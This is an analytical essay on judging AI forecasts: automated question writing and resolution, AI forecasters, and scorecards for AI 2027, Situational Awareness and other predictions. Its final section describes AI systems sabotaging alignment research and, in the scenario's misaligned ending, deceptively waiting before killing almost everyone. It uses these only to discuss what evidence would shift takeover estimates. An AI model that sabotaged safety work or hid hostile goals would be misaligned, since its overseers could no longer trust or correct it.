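Writing and settling questions by hand is slow, and telling several theories apart takes many questions. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch automated both jobs. They gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. The agents searched the web, proposed rough questions and added precise rules, which produced 14,073 questions. Other agents then checked whether each question was good, unambiguous and possible for a machine to settle. After removing duplicates, the team had 1,499 questions due to resolve by the end of 2025.

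In January 2026, three copies of an agent resolved the questions, and a different model broke ties. A human expert checked 100 of the answers, taking 13 minutes on each, a pace at which checking all of them would have taken about 325 hours. The expert found three questions that should have been annulled and four mistakes by the resolver. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulment, about half of Metaculus's rate, and that the resolver is wrong 4.9% of the time.

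The sample is small, so the true annulment rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%, and the error rate from 1.6% to 9.8%. The comparison with Metaculus also favors these questions, because they closed within three months and had less time to develop problems. When other experts rated 149 of the questions, they rejected about 8% as ambiguous or flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting. On their own, the main resolving agents would have answered every question, even where the permitted sources didn't contain an answer. That would be a serious fault for questions about AI, because their sources often disappear.

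AI models can now make the forecasts too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which four leading models forecast disasters. Their median forecast is a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the figure from LEAP's experts. The individual forecasts range from 1.5% to 7.5%, and nobody can yet check which is most accurate.

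There are two reasons to be cautious about AI forecasters. Indicators depend on conditional judgements, and Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. They have also underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, they and the best human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

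AI was not among the twelve topics in Bosse and colleagues' set, and none of their checks tested whether an answer would favour one theory over another. Such a check would be easy to add. An agent could read what each theory's supporters have predicted, estimate the chance of a yes under each theory, and discard any question where the estimates were nearly equal. A believer and a sceptic should then check a sample of these estimates by hand before anyone relies on the rest.

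## Grading published scenarios against events

A scenario links many dated claims in one story, while a forecasting question usually tests only one claim. Readers can therefore check whether events are following the scenario and how fast. *AI 2027* is the best example to study, because its team tried to make it concrete enough for others to check and has since graded it twice.

### A pace for every prediction

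The team's method is to write a detailed, dated account of how they expect AI to develop, wait, check whether events are roughly on track, and then move their forecasts earlier or later to match the speed of events so far. For each numerical prediction, they estimate a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as in the scenario.

For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI's reached that level in October. The increase took six months instead of two, so by a simple count of months, the actual pace was about a third of the scenario's.

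In February 2026, AI Futures Project, the team's organisation, put the overall pace at about 65%. Individual results varied widely.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, but probably no training run larger than GPT-4.5's |

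The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The team grouped the predictions into categories and got between 58% and 66%. Giving each prediction equal weight would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The team had a good reason to prefer categories, which gave the lower figures, because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses.

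A grader could also call the same prediction a success or a clear miss depending on which curve they compare with events. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the team's 2025 model. But it was only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the team had published, which contained an error.

The hardest measure to grade was how much AI speeds up research on AI software. By February the team thought it had overestimated this speed-up at the scenario's starting point. Its new estimate for the end of 2025, nine months into the scenario, was about the same as its old estimate for the start. The scenario may have been nearly right about how fast the speed-up would grow, even though its starting level was too high, and a single figure for the pace of progress can't separate the two. One reader complained that there were hardly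 any good data on this measure, although the forecast of a take-off depends heavily on it.

The team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Some required little foresight. For example, the team concedes that its account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out. Others were too vague to grade, such as the prediction that companies will update their models "frequently", which one reader took to mean every day or week.

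The team turns the grade into a forecast by assuming that progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the take-off from full automation of coding to superintelligence spans 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

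### From behind schedule to ahead of it

By August 2026 the team thought that reality was moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario, and it used 75% as a working figure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. This removed a badly wrong prediction about SWE-bench but also some successful ones, so it's unclear whether the change raised or lowered the grade. The February and August figures therefore don't measure quite the same thing. Grading the original predictions alongside the new set would have allowed a like-for-like comparison.

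The scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", did badly. As far as the team could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority. Leading American companies had also not reached the level of security the scenario predicted for them. The worst numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey the team had picked showed no progress, and the team now wonders whether it should have picked a different measure. A different measure may have been better, but a team that replaces only the measures it fails on will improve its grade whatever happens.

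Three months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put this one indicator five months ahead of the scenario. In Kokotajlo's version of the team's forecasting model, the most aggressive version, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

A speed-up of 1.7 can be ahead of schedule even though the scenario's figure is 1.9 by the end of 2026. The scenario's figure covers only progress on algorithms, while the new one covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. If algorithms normally account for two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve about twice as fast to speed up the total by a factor of 1.7.

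The reversal depends on a very uncertain number. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and the team would have had much less reason to change its mind.

### Good updating or an elastic theory?

The team's forecast dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts up to January 2026. Here AGI means AI that can match the best human experts in almost any kind of mental work.

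| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Some of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than Lifland had expected |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The team's first forecasting models |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; a new model |
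| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | The finished version of that model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks |

In November 2026 the members of the team gave chances of between 35% and 65% that such AI would arrive before 2028.

Several newspapers made these changes look larger than they were by comparing 2027, the year the team had originally thought most likely, with the median from a later forecast. The most likely year usually comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and by January 2026 it had moved two to three years later, to the end of 2030.

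There is a good case that the team is updating honestly. It publishes its forecasts with dates and reasons, and it moved them later when progress was slower than it expected and earlier when progress picked up. If the team always found a reason to expect AGI sooner, or pushed its deadline back every year, its forecasts would have moved in only one direction.

But some of the changes were to the yardstick. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One of their reasons was that he no longer thought AI would have to complete tasks that take a person three years. He lowered the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks doubles every four months, as he then estimated, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by

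log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6.3 months

So roughly a third of the change may have come from a new view of what the measurements mean rather than from the measurements themselves. This is fine if using the model taught him something, but it would be better to set the requirement before the next model comes out.

In the November update, the team had to explain a result that was very unlikely under its own model. One method kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's findings. In the remaining futures, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027, three months after the update. This is a legitimate way to use evidence if the model is basically right. But the result is also a reason to distrust the model, because it would raise the odds in favor of a rival model that had given it a 20% chance by a factor of at least five. The team looked for what had gone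 wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. It also used several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

By Lakatos's standard, the change counts in the team's favour if it leads to new predictions that could fail, and it does. All the members who took part now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. But they define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so both sides could claim to be right at the end of 2027. The team already extrapolates from a graph of how many of Anthropic's research tasks are automated, so it could name a level on that graph and say how much its confidence would fall if Anthropic hadn't reached it by that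 date.

Mowshowitz thinks the team moved in the right direction but late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their pace of development for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Lifland's past forecasts give some support to the criticism that the team moved late. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median moved from 2060 to 2031 in five steps, all toward earlier dates, which suggests he changed his mind too little each time.

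### Critics of the model and of the grade

The most detailed attack on the forecast came in June 2025 from a blogger called titotal, who thought that the model behind it was simply bad. One problem is easy to show with a little arithmetic. In one version of the model, the length of tasks that AI can do takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to

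4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months, the length of tasks AI can do becomes infinite, whether it starts at an hour or a second. This version therefore predicts fully automated coding by about the beginning of 2029, almost regardless of how capable AI was in 2025. There is an argument for some curve of this kind, because an AI that could do any task, however long, would have no finite limit, but that doesn't justify a rate of 10% in particular.

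AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded a few mistakes and rejected most of the criticisms. However, corrections to the model were part of the reason Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025.

He had never fully trusted the model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while he gave 2030. In August 2026 he still thought his own date looked better, but by November he expected AI to take over research in 2027. If that happens, the original model will have been too slow. Titotal's objections to its structure will be as good as they were before, since getting a date roughly right is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

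Another criticism is about what the benchmarks measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their research. An extrapolation from benchmark scores suggested that, by September 2026, AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times Naam's figure for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his figure for Google (about 9 minutes). He also found that the task lengths on the original *AI 2027* curve were more than 100 times too long for both companies.

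Naam's critics replied that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Some gap is also expected because real work is less tidy than a benchmark, but a factor of a hundred is too large to dismiss. If AI still fails at most messy research tasks, good benchmark results may be a poor guide to when it will replace researchers. Naam points out that Anthropic has not published comparable data. If it did, and its models also managed only tasks that take minutes, the team's November forecast would look much too early.

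Events have moved at 75% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, but most other forecasts were less accurate. In October 2026, Todd scored many predictions from the previous 18 months and found *AI 2027* among the most accurate, because nearly everyone else had expected slower progress. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

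Sceptics have made dated predictions too. *My AI predictions for 2027* says that at the end of 2027 AI still won't be able to write clever prose, invent products that people want or make important scientific breakthroughs, "except by accident". AI's mathematical results in 2026 already make the last of these predictions look wrong, unless those results count as accidents. Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the author's predictions in the median case, and that *AI 2027* had been roughly his 80th-percentile forecast for the speed of progress. Grading the scenario is therefore not the same as grading Lifland. He expected progress at somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace, so seeing it should hardly have changed his mind.

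### Three other scorecards

Several graders have assessed Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which argued in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) marked three of its main predictions as on track, those about investment, the growth of effective computing power and models outperforming college graduates. It marked one as wrong, the prediction that open models would fade, and listed two as open and two as too early to judge.

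The two-year scorecard lists what would change its verdicts, which is its best feature. For instance, the verdict on open models would go from "wrong" back to "open" if those models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. The AGI verdict will become "wrong" if no system has automated a meaningful fraction of AI research engineering by January 1, 2028. The grader admits that "meaningful" still needs a definition and asks readers for suggestions.

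A condition for changing a grade can be set in advance and still be too hard to meet. On the scorecard, the prediction of continued scaling would be graded wrong if the next generation of models fell more than a factor of ten below the trend, or if a major company publicly gave up on scaling. But Aschenbrenner predicted that effective computing power would grow about tenfold each year, so progress could fall almost a year behind and still count as on track. For open models, a lag of three to six months was enough to grade the prediction wrong, but even a lag of 17 months would not reopen that grade. One reader thought "wrong" was already too harsh, since investors clearly believe that closed models keep an advantage.

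The grader is not Aschenbrenner, which removes one conflict of interest, but runs a website that hosts the scorecard. Claude did much of the scorecard's research and drafting, and Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do?* (2026), an earlier evaluation that the scorecard draws on, also relied heavily on Claude. Agreement between the two would therefore be less reassuring than agreement between people who had examined the evidence separately.

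The annual State of AI Report has a much longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The success rate is 48% if partial hits get no credit, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they get full credit. The treatment of partial hits matters even more for the latest ten predictions. Two were hits and five were partial hits, so the rate could be anything from 20% to 70%.

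A success rate of 48% isn't necessarily bad. Many of the predictions were about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without being useful. But the rate is hard to judge because the report doesn't give probabilities. A 48% rate would show excellent calibration if the report had given each prediction a 50% chance, but severe overconfidence if it had given each a 90% chance.

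Predictions that the *State of AI Report* marked as misses often came true later. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The report rightly does not revise such verdicts. The *AI 2027* team, by contrast, would give a late event partial credit based on how fast progress was compared with the forecast. Partial credit helps estimate the speed of progress, but it makes it harder to say that a prediction has failed.

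In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, the report scored 75% on industry and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, with half credit included. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so the difference is suggestive at most. *AI 2027* was similarly more accurate about technology than about the Chinese government's actions.

In January 2026, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. She scored these forecasts in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

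| Area | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film fit for a festival | Not done |
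| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper worthy of a top journal | Arguably done |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by December, and it had completed or arguably completed around four by mid-August. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone can't establish this, because if each of the five easier tasks had a true probability of 80% and the tasks were independent, AI would still complete all five by the end of the year about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

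The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. The two AI models that helped Cotra gave different answers about whether AI could already organise the party. She counted the mathematics paper as "beaten in spirit" because AI had proved enough new results, but other people told her that it couldn't yet explain them well enough to write the paper.

Unlike the *AI 2027* team, Cotra doesn't automatically predict that more extreme events will come sooner when AI reaches early milestones ahead of her forecasts. She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. The same bias probably affects every scorecard here, because graders can check a benchmark score or a revenue figure much more easily than they can check whether an AI system has good judgement.

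### Late, wrong or too easy

Most of these graders have a stake in the result. The *AI 2027* team has often been hard on itself, but readers shouldn't have to depend on that. Before publication, a scenario's writers could choose a sceptic and a supporter to grade it later, and then publish both grades.

They could also attach a probability to each prediction. Otherwise a long list of safe predictions can hide a few bad misses. Suppose a scenario makes twenty predictions, fifteen of which nearly everyone expects to come true. If those fifteen do, along with only one of the other five, the scenario scores 80% even though it got four of its five distinctive predictions wrong. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the rest of this section that have no named source.)

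Probabilities would also be fairer to the writers. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says the team forced itself to be specific even where it was very unsure. For example, it gave the AIs in the story particular goals that it thought were only about 10% or 20% likely. If real systems turn out to have different goals, the team will have been wrong in a way it expected.

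Stretching the scenario's timeline also makes its predictions hard to falsify, because one that never comes true can always look merely late. The team's method allows for events "veering off in a different direction entirely", but the team needs to say when it would conclude that this has happened. It could start with "China Wakes Up". If the scenario has China centralising its AI projects about 15 months after publication, then at 75% of the scenario's pace this should happen after 20 months, in December 2026, and at 65% by about March 2027. If China still hasn't done so by summer 2027, the team should call the prediction wrong, however well the rest of the scenario is doing.

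Even a perfect grade so far would provide little evidence about takeover. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly describes AI getting better, especially at coding, and starting to speed up AI research. Many people who expect no takeover agree with that part. Suppose someone considers three possible futures, and the scenario's early predictions then come true.

| Possible future | Probability before | Chance that the early predictions come true | Probability after |
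|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, then takeover | 10% | 80% | 15% |
| Fast progress, no takeover | 40% | 80% | 58% |
| Slower progress | 50% | 30% | 27% |

The probability of takeover rises from 10% to about 15%, but only because slower progress has become less likely. Fast progress without a takeover is still four times as likely as fast progress with one. More successes of the same kind could never raise the probability of takeover above 20%, because they can't change that ratio.

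The scenario has two endings, which share the same story until a committee decides whether to slow down. In both, AI becomes superintelligent and the United States and China make a deal. The American AIs are aligned in one ending and misaligned in the other, where they wait until 2030 before killing almost everyone. Someone who followed only benchmarks, revenue and diplomacy might not be able to tell which ending they were in.

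A few events in the scenario would be more informative. For example, in 2027, staff at the leading company notice signs that its AIs are sabotaging alignment research. If signs that strong were six times as likely in futures that end in takeover as in others, seeing them would raise the probability of takeover from 15% to about 50%. Testing one such prediction would tell us more about the risk of takeover than any number of correct revenue forecasts, so the team should say now what evidence of sabotage it would accept and how confident it is that investigators would find some by the end of 2027.
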